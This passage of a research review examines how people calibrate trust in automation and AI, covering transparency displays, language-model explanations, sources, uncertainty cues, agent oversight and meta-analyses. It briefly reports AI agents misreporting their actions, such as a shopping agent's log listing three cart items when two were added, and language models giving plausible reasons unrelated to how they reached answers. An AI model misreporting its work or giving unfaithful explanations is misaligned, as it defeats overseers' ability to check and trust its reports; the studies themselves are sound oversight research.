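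The same experiment could also produce a very strong but equally uninformative result about calibration. Suppose the experimenter scores calibration as the share of the AI's suggestions that a person handles correctly, and performance as the share of searches that succeed. If searches nearly always succeed when the person handles the suggestion correctly and fail when they don't, the two scores are almost identical. Calibration will then "explain" over 90 per cent of the variation in performance, even if everyone decided at random.

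### Proposals that await a test

Some models have not yet been tested as a whole. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) proposes one in which the person and the machine keep adjusting to each other, whereas in the Army's experiments only the person adjusted. Each predicts how trustworthy the other will be, watches what happens and corrects the prediction. Over time they build up "relationship equity", a running balance of what each has done to help or burden the other. The machine can also lower the person's expectations when trust is too high, or try to repair trust when it is too low.

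A proper test would need a machine that estimates a person's trust and changes its behaviour accordingly, a comparison group whose machine doesn't, and enough sessions for the balance to build up. De Visser and colleagues recognise that validating such models requires studies of how trust grows and recovers, and good ways to measure it. The studies they describe cover only parts of the model. In one, people watched an algorithm make errors, and their brain signals differed depending on whether the algorithm was reliable. In another, people questioned a GPT-based agent about moral problems. They rated it highly trustworthy but had little intention of relying on it, which is another sign that trust doesn't always lead to reliance.

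They also describe an experiment on supervising four drones, evidently the one that Shaw reported. Some students knew that one drone was faulty and the other three were perfect. They still checked the perfect drones more often, and trusted them less, than students who knew that all four were perfect. Disclosing accurate information about each drone did not fully stop distrust from spreading. The experiment didn't test mutual adaptation, because the drones did not adapt to the students.

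De Visser and colleagues define trust as the process of setting and updating a policy for dealing with another agent in risky situations. Such a policy is close to behaviour, so experimenters who use this definition will struggle to separate trust from reliance.

In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose a system for emergencies, where people may have to work with an unfamiliar AI at once. It is meant to support "swift trust", the trust that members of temporary teams place in one another before they have had time to earn it. Sensors would track the operator's brain activity, heartbeat and gaze, and software would use the readings to infer workload, stress and mood. Rules would combine these estimates with the AI's recent performance to estimate whether trust is low, medium or high. The system would then change the timing, length and detail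 of its explanations.

The only data behind the proposal come from the earlier studies that Fernando and colleagues used to derive their rules. Some of the rules look doubtful even before they are tested. Under one rule, the combination of low workload, low stress and neutral mood always indicates high trust, however badly the AI is performing. Under another, high workload indicates low trust, although the experiments in Patton's review gave conflicting results on how workload affects trust.

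A more serious problem is that when the AI performs badly, the framework recommends corrective or reassuring explanations "to recover trust". People ought to trust an AI less when it performs badly, so reassurance that worked would make calibration worse. Fernando and colleagues mention calibration and want safeguards against misplaced trust, but they also say that the ultimate goal of the explanations is to increase trust and reduce workload. A trial could meet that goal even if people were still relying on a bad system.

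They plan to evaluate the framework in simulated emergencies, which would be a real test if people took part. They also suggest using large numbers of AI-generated characters instead of people. The characters might expose faults in the software, but their trust would depend on how their designers modelled people, much as it did in the military simulation.

### Trust without transparency

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that "trust does not require transparency". Soldiers work with combat dogs whose minds they can't see into, and learn through long familiarity when a dog is likely to misbehave. Wood wants people to work with opaque AI systems in the same way, as "handlers" rather than users. Handlers would be present while engineers trained the system, try to trick or break it, and have a say in how engineers repaired or retrained it after a mistake.

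Wood is right that people can trust something opaque, since they trust one another. But calibration models concern whether a machine deserves that trust, and someone can completely trust an opaque machine that doesn't deserve it. To replace those models, Wood would need to show that familiarity calibrates trust at least as well as disclosure does.

Wood's evidence for that is an analogy with pet owners, who may trust their animals much more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why animals behave as they do. A footnote adds that owners can sense when something is "off" but are not always as good at predicting the animals' behaviour. This partly counts against the claim, because trust that grows faster than the ability to predict is close to a definition of overtrust.

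AI systems also differ from dogs in ways that affect familiarity. Wood notes that a networked AI can spread one mistake across many machines. An update can also change a system's behavior overnight, which could make a handler's feel for the old version misleading.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a military-focused report on research needs, likewise cites human-animal teams as a case where transparency may not be necessary or possible, but doesn't test the idea either. An experiment could give one group several weeks of handling a system, including trying to break it, a second group the same amount of time with a display that explains the system's decisions, and a third group both. Everyone would then predict which new cases the system would get wrong. If the first group predicted best, that would be strong evidence for Wood's view. Wood accepts the need for such research,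 because explanations might help a handler anticipate errors or might dull their intuition.

### Why direct tests are scarce

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that US defence research tended to "build trust into the system" more than it studied people and machines together. This is partly because engineers can specify and certify what a system does. In the report's example, a soldier driving one truck in a partly uncrewed convoy needs to know what the system will do at an obstacle. Engineers can write that requirement down, build a function that shows the soldier what the system will do, and certify through verification that it works. Whether the soldier then relies on the convoy at the right moments is a separate question, and is harder to specify in a contract.

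Konaev and colleagues searched US military research budgets for 2020 and found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (about 2 per cent) and 11 of 287 related to AI (about 4 per cent). These figures overstate the neglect of trust, because many other components mentioned related qualities such as reliability or explainability. But Konaev and colleagues point out that those are properties of a system, and a system can have them without people trusting it appropriately.

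They also explain the omission by saying that trust is abstract and hard to measure, and that the technology has developed faster than research on teams. The difficulty of measuring trust doesn't entirely excuse the omission, since researchers can at least compare how accurate people expect a machine to be with how accurate it has been.

Researchers also disagree about how they want trust to change, so the same finding can count for or against transparency, as with the Army's other trust results. Konaev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted the Army's supply robot less after it made errors, and a transparent display did not reduce this effect. They take this as a sign that reliability may matter more than transparency. But people should trust a robot less when it makes errors, so a display that prevented the drop might have done harm.

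Fields also have different standards of evidence, though researchers in each might say they are evaluating a model. Maathuis and Cools follow design science research, in which researchers build something and demonstrate it on a use case. Their simulation meets that standard, but an experimental psychologist would regard it as a source of hypotheses.

Literature reviews can also offer untested advice. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) surveys 100 studies of autonomous ships and proposes a framework that would monitor a remote operator's state and adjust what the system explains and when. A study could qualify by discussing trust, interface design or regulation, so the total doesn't show how many tested a display on people. The framework would need its own test even if all its parts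 had passed one, because an operator who has learned to read a fixed display may do worse when software keeps changing it based on a guess about their workload.

The National Academies called for much of the missing research in 2022. Their report found that studies of transparency varied widely in the information they disclosed. The Academies asked which information is most valuable, for which tasks and users, and under how much time pressure. They also asked whether people should get it during a task, beforehand in training, or afterwards in a debriefing. To study trust, they called for new test environments and measures, and field studies of how people work with AI.

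That agenda would require many participants. Showing or hiding each of four types of information gives 16 possible displays. Testing each display at two levels of time pressure, with both novices and experts, gives 64 conditions. With a separate group of 30 people for each condition, the experiment would need 1,920 participants, half of them experts. Researchers can reduce the number by using the same people in several conditions or leaving out some combinations, but it would still be hard to recruit enough nuclear operators and military pilots.

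The same report may also show why there has been little pressure to pay for such work. Sponsors who already accept the models have little reason to fund an experiment that might refute them. The report says that "the benefits of transparency are apparent" just before it asks which kinds of transparency are beneficial. The National Academies also state, as the committee's judgment, that human-AI teams will not outperform people or AI alone unless the people can, among other things, understand the AI and trust it appropriately.

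## Experiments with machine-learned advice and language models

Most of the aids in the experiments described so far were scripts whose errors the experimenters had planned. A machine-learned system learns its rules from data, so even its designers may not know why it gets one case right and a similar one wrong. A language model, the kind of learned system behind chatbots, can also write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Results with these newer systems mostly match those of the vehicle studies. With more disclosure, people often accept more advice but seldom catch more errors. The main exception is links to sources that people can check.

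### Predicting people's incomes

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that showing people a learned model's confidence scores changed which predictions they accepted but did not improve their decisions. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from a model about as accurate as the people themselves. Adding explanations made people accept more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

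Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested whether it helps to tell people where a model is strong or weak. Participants saw facts about a real Californian, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Their AI helper, which combined the predictions of many simple decision trees, was right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers trained another decision tree to predict the helper's errors and used it to group cases, so that the display could show how often the helper was right about "similar individuals".

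The 272 participants did 10 practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus. They learned after every case whether they had been right.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

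People using either of the last two displays did better than both people alone and the AI alone. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that this is unusual. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers collected data from the group without AI separately, so comparisons with that group aren't randomized. The paper's figures also imply that an overall test for differences among the five groups narrowly missed significance (*p* ≈ 0.06).

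How people handled the AI's errors is more informative. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose these eight so that the extra number was below 80 per cent in four of them, which was a fair warning, and falsely reassuring in the other four. The next table compares the odds of following the AI (the chance of following it divided by the chance of not following it) with the odds among people who saw only predictions.

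| Extra information | AI right | AI wrong, with a warning | AI wrong, with false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.1 times | 0.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 times | 0.6 times | 1.9 times |

People rejected more bad advice when the displayed confidence was low and accepted more of it when the confidence was high. Across all eight errors, neither display significantly changed how often people followed wrong advice. In practice, the value of such a display would depend on what share of a model's errors come with high confidence, which the researchers had fixed at half.

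Behzad and colleagues conclude that both displays helped people calibrate their trust, and that the one about similar people helped slightly more. But the difference between the two displays was not significant, and "trust" here means following the AI. How far people said they had trusted the AI did not differ significantly between groups.

### Language models that give reasons and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta was wrong on half of the questions. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The accuracy, sensitivity and response bias in the table below are calculated from the average rates of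 agreement.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 44.5% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 47.7% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 52.6% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 51.5% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

Sensitivity starts below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones. Explanations mainly made people more inclined to agree with Theta. Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, an effect that the models of transparency predict but the vehicle displays did not produce.

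Even so, people with sources accepted 68 per cent of the wrong answers. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. People were right 60 per cent of the time when they had opened one and 49 per cent when they had not, although people who click may simply be more careful. The sources were mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer.

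Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. People agreed with 70 per cent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. This suggests that people scrutinised the explanations a little, but not much, given that the explanations disproved the answers. Because there were only three such questions, differences between the questions may also account for part of the gap.

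Step-by-step reasoning has a similar weakness. In *Critical or Compliant?*, researchers planted errors in a model's reasoning. People who agreed with the model's verdict tended to trust the model and miss the errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

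### Language models that show their uncertainty

A long answer can contain one doubtful claim among several sound ones, so a single confidence score may hide the part that needs checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared ways of showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and a language model's answers, half of them wrong. Before deciding, participants could open links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step in a diagram of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

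| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more or less accurate. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Scoring each step did not change how often people agreed, but they checked less, searching the web on 25 per cent of questions instead of 34 per cent and opening fewer links. Greater transparency had also reduced independent checking in the vehicle experiment with a calculator. Less checking is riskier here because the same model produces both the answer and the uncertainty scores.

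The displays may have had little chance to help users in this experiment. The researchers balanced the questions for correctness and level of uncertainty. If they did this by making right and wrong answers look equally uncertain, the displays carried no information about which answers to reject, and even a perfectly rational user could not have benefited from them. The displays also used different methods to calculate and show uncertainty, so the results can't isolate the effect of finer detail.

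Other studies have had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which uncertainty cues reduced overreliance and another in which highlighting confidence helped people catch errors. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a case in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, without making them more accurate. Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who read why an AI was uncertain were no more or less confident in their decisions than people who read no explanation, and both groups reported relying on the AI about equally.

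### Learning from experience

In many of the experiments where people adjusted to a machine's reliability, including those on vehicles and incomes, participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. Chatbot users often never find out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this feedback matters in four experiments.

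Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They used the fifth conversation to measure how much the model's earlier accuracy affected its influence.

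When people learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent. Without feedback, the two kinds of model were about equally persuasive, at 38 and 48 per cent respectively. People could question the model and read its arguments at length, but without feedback they could not tell from this that it had been wrong every time.

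This is strong evidence against the idea that people can calibrate their trust from a machine's reasoning alone, at least on subjects they don't know well. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary study got fewer than half right, so participants had little knowledge to check the arguments against. An expert might have spotted misleading arguments sooner. The researchers also told the models which positions to argue for, which may make them more persuasive than an assistant that is merely mistaken.

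### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

The vehicle aid's bars showed the numbers it had used to make its choice, but a language model may write a justification for an answer that it reached in some other way.

Kim and colleagues' preparation for their experiment illustrates the problem. To get explanations for Theta's wrong answers, they asked ChatGPT why each wrong answer was the correct one. The reasons it gave can't describe how it arrived at the answer, since the researchers had chosen the answer themselves. Yet these responses were similar to those ChatGPT gave when asked only the question.

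Such an explanation can still help someone check an answer, since a valid proof is valid however the model found it. But it may not help them predict the model's next mistake. For example, a planning aid might have learned to recommend whichever vehicle comes first on its list, but justify vehicle A by pointing to its better camera. The operator checks the camera, finds that the claim is true and accepts the recommendation. The check doesn't reveal that the aid chooses by list order, which will eventually lead it to recommend the wrong vehicle.

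This also makes the SAT model harder to verify, because a plausible but false explanation of the agent's reasoning would look the same on a level 2 display as a true one. To measure the harm, researchers could train a model with a known flaw and write two sets of explanations, one that mentions the flaw and one that gives other plausible reasons. If people who read the first set were better at predicting the model's errors, the difference would show how much faithful explanations help.

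### Supervising agents

An AI agent built on a language model carries out a task in many steps, such as browsing websites or writing and running code. It can misreport its actions as well as its reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who used a web-browsing agent to order a pizza and side dishes. The person believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

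In the main experiment, 12 employees of a large technology firm each judged the results of eight web searches completed by an agent, half of which were wrong. For four searches, they had the agent's usual record of text and screenshots. For the other four, they also had a list of the task's requirements, marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

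Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, or from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The paper's figures imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display, so the gain came entirely from accepting two more correct results. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the usual record and 4.8 with the new display. The check marks may have caused this difference, because they followed the agent's own reasoning and showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. The vehicle aid's "better" labels had the same flaw. With only 12 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

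Counting hits and correct rejections works for these searches because each one ended in a single answer, but many agent tasks don't end that way. An agent that plans a family's museum visit chooses a website, a date and a type of ticket, and the family may accept the plan after changing one part of it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people also changed their minds during a task about what counted as a good result. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) points out that agents can make important choices without showing them to the user, who then can't accept or reject them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might fail. Without a list of errors, an experimenter can't calculate how many of them people caught.

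Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, avoided this problem by planting errors and recording how far people got towards fixing them. Each of 36 people used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the functions contained a defect that the required tests did not catch, and participants knew that those tests covered only basic behaviour. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. The researchers had usable results for 71 of these hidden defects.

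| Stage reached | Defects (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 (39 per cent). The largest drop came after the first stage. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran the example they had received or asked the agent to check its own work. To expose the billing error, they had to read the code closely or try a charge with an equal refund and see that the balance wasn't zero.

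People rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. After they saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, but their confidence did not become noticeably more accurate. Practice may explain part of the improvement. The experiment doesn't test transparency, because the researchers did not vary what the agent disclosed.

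Scoring each stage gives a designer much more information than a single success rate, but it means returning to short tasks with errors that the experimenter chose. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks like these or consists of concepts and arguments.

### Statistical calibration in teams

Some computer scientists would rather combine the person's judgement with the AI's using a formula, or let software decide which of them handles each case. In their work, "calibration" means statistical calibration, which is a property of stated probabilities rather than of a person's trust. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this sense if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain.

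Statistical calibration does not guarantee calibrated trust, because users can ignore even perfectly calibrated probabilities. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, cite a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to do better when the AI's stated confidence was skewed than when it was accurate. In another, by Cao and colleagues, confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated.

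Nalisnick and colleagues start with a person and an AI who are both statistically calibrated and ask whether the team will be too. They define calibration relative to groups of cases. A predictor is calibrated for a set of groups if, within each group,

stated probability of an outcome = actual share of cases with that outcome

Calibration is easy across a large group but requires more knowledge within smaller ones. A doctor who quotes every patient the average rate of a disease is calibrated for the population as a whole, but can't tell which patients are more likely to have it.

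They prove that a formula which combines the two judgements can keep the AI's calibration but generally loses the person's. An invented example shows why. A doctor sees equal numbers of two kinds of patient. Of the first kind, 90 per cent have a disease, and of the second kind, 60 per cent. The doctor knows both rates, but the AI can't tell the two kinds apart. As in the paper's model, the doctor reports only a verdict, "disease" or "healthy", and gives each verdict as often as it is true for that kind of patient. Among patients with a verdict of "disease", 60 per cent are then of the first kind, so the best combined estimate is

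0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

This is correct on average, but too low for the first kind of patient and too high for the second. The doctor knew the difference, but the one-word verdict left it out. People are usually poor at stating well-calibrated probabilities, so asking for a probability instead is not an easy remedy.

Combining an AI's opinion with a person's can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose an AI has extracted everything useful from a scan and gives an 80 per cent chance of disease, which is odds of 4 to 1. A doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time looks at the same scan and agrees. A common method treats the two opinions as independent and multiplies their odds to get 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. The true chance is still 80 per cent, because the doctor's opinion added no new information.

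Experimental results were consistent with this analysis. On a set of nearly 29,000 human classifications of images, the best-calibrated version of an AI never produced the best combined predictions. The best-calibrated version did produce the best combined predictions in a second test, on pictures of skin lesions, where the AI saw only the picture and a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body.

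Delegation avoids the problem of combining, since only the person or the AI decides each case. The difficulty passes to the rule that assigns the cases. The best rule gives a case to the person when

P(person is right | what the rule can see) > the AI's confidence

The rule must therefore identify the cases where the person is better than the AI, and this gets harder as the person's expertise becomes more specific. Suppose that the AI is right on 80 per cent of scans of a certain kind. The doctor has also read the patients' histories, half of which are revealing. The doctor is right on 95 per cent of the cases with revealing histories and 55 per cent of the rest, an average of 75. A rule that uses only the scans will give every case to the AI and get 80 per cent right, however much more scan data it has. If the AI does equally well on both halves, a rule that also used the histories would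 send the revealing cases to the doctor and get 87.5 per cent right.

The assignment rule thus depends on the same knowledge as Okamura and Yamada's warning cues. Delegation can spare the person from judging when to trust the AI, but someone still has to find out when the AI is reliable.

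## What reviews and meta-analyses find across the experiments

Each experiment tests a few displays on one task, so no single experiment can show whether disclosure helps in general. Several researchers have combined the experiments, and their conclusions range from a large benefit to no reliable benefit, mostly because they included different experiments, defined transparency differently and made different comparisons.

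### Reviews that count results

In 2020, two teams each reviewed five experiments, two of which appeared in both reviews. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft reviewed tests of the SAT model and Lyons's model and, according to van de Merwe and colleagues, found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, though disclosing more did not consistently improve performance. They also noted that transparency might increase workload, since one study had detected an increase from pupil size. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, judged the attempts to validate the models incomplete or inconclusive.

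These conclusions differ less than they seem to, because a transparent display can help people even if experiments haven't confirmed the model behind it. Bhaskara's team asked whether such displays tend to help, while Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson asked whether experiments had confirmed the models.

In 2022, van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed a wider range of experiments, whether or not they were based on a model of transparency. From 1,714 records, they selected 17 experiments that concerned safety-critical work, compared degrees of transparency, and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. The results were promising when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, usually without extra workload. They were unclear when people only monitored the agent.

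For proposals, the review lists three experiments in which transparency improved people's decisions. They are Mercado and colleagues' planning study, its repetition by Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, and a study of the Australian aid called the Recommender, evidently the one Bhaskara and colleagues published in 2021. Yet Tatasciore and colleagues say that in the Recommender experiment, greater transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Both summaries could be right if some of the added information helped and some did harm. But someone who read only the review would conclude that no study had reported a fall in decision accuracy.

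Counting results also makes small experiments look like evidence against an effect. Suppose a display has a medium-sized benefit, and each experiment compares two groups of 20 people. Only about one experiment in three would find a significant difference, so about six out of seventeen would find one even if the display helped every time. The experiments in the review had between 10 and 176 participants. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not do a more rigorous quantitative comparison because some papers reported few statistics or none.

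The review may also overstate benefits, because it covers only peer-reviewed papers and researchers may find it easier to publish a benefit than a null result.

### A large benefit or no reliable benefit

A meta-analysis puts the results on a common scale and averages them, giving small experiments less weight without treating them as failures. The usual scale is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If operators' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a large effect is about eight points.

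Two meta-analyses of automation transparency from 2023 reached different conclusions. According to Pharmer and colleagues' summary, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also improved situation awareness and made people depend on automation more. In her doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (2023), Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

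The two analyses differ greatly in size. Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in Sargent and colleagues' work. She found 46 eligible experiments herself, 30 of which measured task performance, but the analysis she reports contains only ten. With so few experiments, failing to find an average benefit does not come close to establishing that there is none.

The reviews also define transparency differently. Sargent and colleagues included confidence ratings, instructions about how an algorithm works, and displays of the raw data that automation bases its advice on. Raw data can raise accuracy without revealing anything about the automation, because it lets people do the task themselves. Rajabiyazdi included only randomised experiments that gave people information about the automation.

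The choice of comparison matters at least as much. Rajabiyazdi grouped experiments by whether they added one type of information, two, or more. For example, Mercado and colleagues' fullest display adds both reasons and uncertainty to their sparsest, so that comparison doesn't belong in the same average as one that adds only reasons. According to Rajabiyazdi, Sargent and colleagues did not specify a basis for comparing their studies. If many of their displays added several types of information at once, a designer couldn't tell which type produced the average benefit, even if that benefit was large.

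The increase in dependence also makes Sargent and colleagues' result harder to interpret, because agreeing more often with a mostly reliable aid raises accuracy by itself. They examined automation failures as well as normal operation, which is the right way to check for this effect.

Rajabiyazdi's comparisons are cleaner, but her meta-analysis is unfinished. She had not yet assessed publication bias or the quality of the experiments. She also had not analysed the 38 experiments that measured trust, or those that measured workload and situation awareness. Her publication list for the project includes the thesis and the 2020 review, but no journal version of the meta-analysis.

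The ten experiments also provide little evidence about where transparency helps. Six gave participants multiple tasks, two gave them two tasks and two gave them one. Eight required intermediate skill, one required basic skill and one required high skill. With groups this small, a single unusual experiment could easily account for a difference between them.

Rajabiyazdi's own experiment on industrial maintenance also found no sign of a benefit. Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic system parts, such as a pump or a valve, with help from a machine-learning model. Each student used three displays in varying order. One graphed how heavily each sensor reading had counted, another showed the model's decision rules, and the third showed both.

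Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that giving a rationale improved reliance, trust, task performance or workload. With 24 people, though, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. None of the three displays she lists left out the reasons altogether, so comparing them can't show whether giving reasons is better than giving none.

### Why an average can mislead a designer

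Rajabiyazdi, like the Australian researchers, used a random-effects model, which lets the true effect of transparency differ between settings. A fixed-effect model would assume that every experiment measures the same true effect and that results differ only by chance, which is hard to believe when one experiment adds a confidence label and another adds two screens to a nuclear control room.

Suppose ten experiments each compare a fuller display with a sparser one, using two groups of 50 people. Their effects on accuracy are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.3.

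With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.04 between the results. The actual variance is about 0.127. The remaining 0.087, called τ² (tau squared), reflects real differences between settings. Its square root, about 0.29, is the standard deviation of the true effects. The standard error (SE) of the average is √(0.127 / 10), or about 0.11.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 0.05 to 0.55, so the fuller displays helped on average. But a designer with a new display wants to know what that display will do. The prediction interval answers this question:

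average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

The multiplier *t* depends on the number of experiments and is about 2.3 for ten of them. The interval is therefore

0.3 ± 2.3 × √(0.087 + 0.013) ≈ −0.43 to 1.03

The new display might do moderate harm or a great deal of good. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the chance of harm is nearly one in five, even though the average benefit is statistically significant.

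More experiments of the same kind would shrink SE but not τ². With a thousand, the designer would know the average almost exactly, but the prediction interval would still run from about −0.3 to 0.9. To narrow it much further, researchers would have to find out what distinguishes the displays that help from those that harm.

### What explanations add to AI advice

Newer meta-analyses cover learned AI systems and show how much the results depend on what is being compared. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) in which people made classification decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, some with explanations and some without.

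| Group tested | Compared with | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI advice and explanations | People alone | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | Haag |
| People with AI advice and explanations | People with AI advice only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | Haag |
| People with AI | People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| People with AI | The better of the person and the AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | Vaccaro and colleagues |

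A researcher who compared explained advice with no advice could report a medium-sized benefit, but nearly all of it would come from the advice. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the explanations add about one point.

Even that average may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or dropping participants after the fact. Explanations had an effect of 0.28 in the studies at high risk and 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

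A rough calculation from Haag's figures gives a prediction interval of about −0.35 to 0.5, so explanations in a new system could still noticeably help or harm. Much of that spread comes from five unusual results, without which the interval would be about −0.1 to 0.3.

Haag's inclusion rules leave out much of the human factors evidence. He excluded experiments in which the same people used several kinds of support, because practice with one could affect performance with the next. This removed Mercado and colleagues' study and most of the Australian vehicle experiments. He also excluded explanations that people did not see during the task. Some of his "advice only" groups also saw the AI's confidence, which may have made the benefit of explanations look smaller. Haag's small effect and Sargent and colleagues' large one therefore come partly from different experiments.

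Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence information significantly affected how well people and AI performed together, and they suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both. Their evidence on explanations is weaker than Haag's because they compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and those also differed in task, participants and AI. The results varied enormously, so an effect as small as 0.09 would be easy to miss. Still, Haag's comparisons within experiments support a similar conclusion.

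What did matter was who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination beat both, with an average effect of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
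| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The meta-analysis suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. If so, a display may matter less than whether its user knows enough to judge what it shows. The experiments in the meta-analysis can't confirm this because none of them randomly assigned expertise.

### Whether people find out if they were right

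In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that Vaccaro and colleagues' conclusion is too pessimistic. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were given the right answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of 30 cases with no practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

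Berger and colleagues compared each team with the better of the person and the AI alone. The average effect was 0.30 when people had both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 when they had explanations without feedback. Averaging all the experiments with explanations would hide this contrast. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

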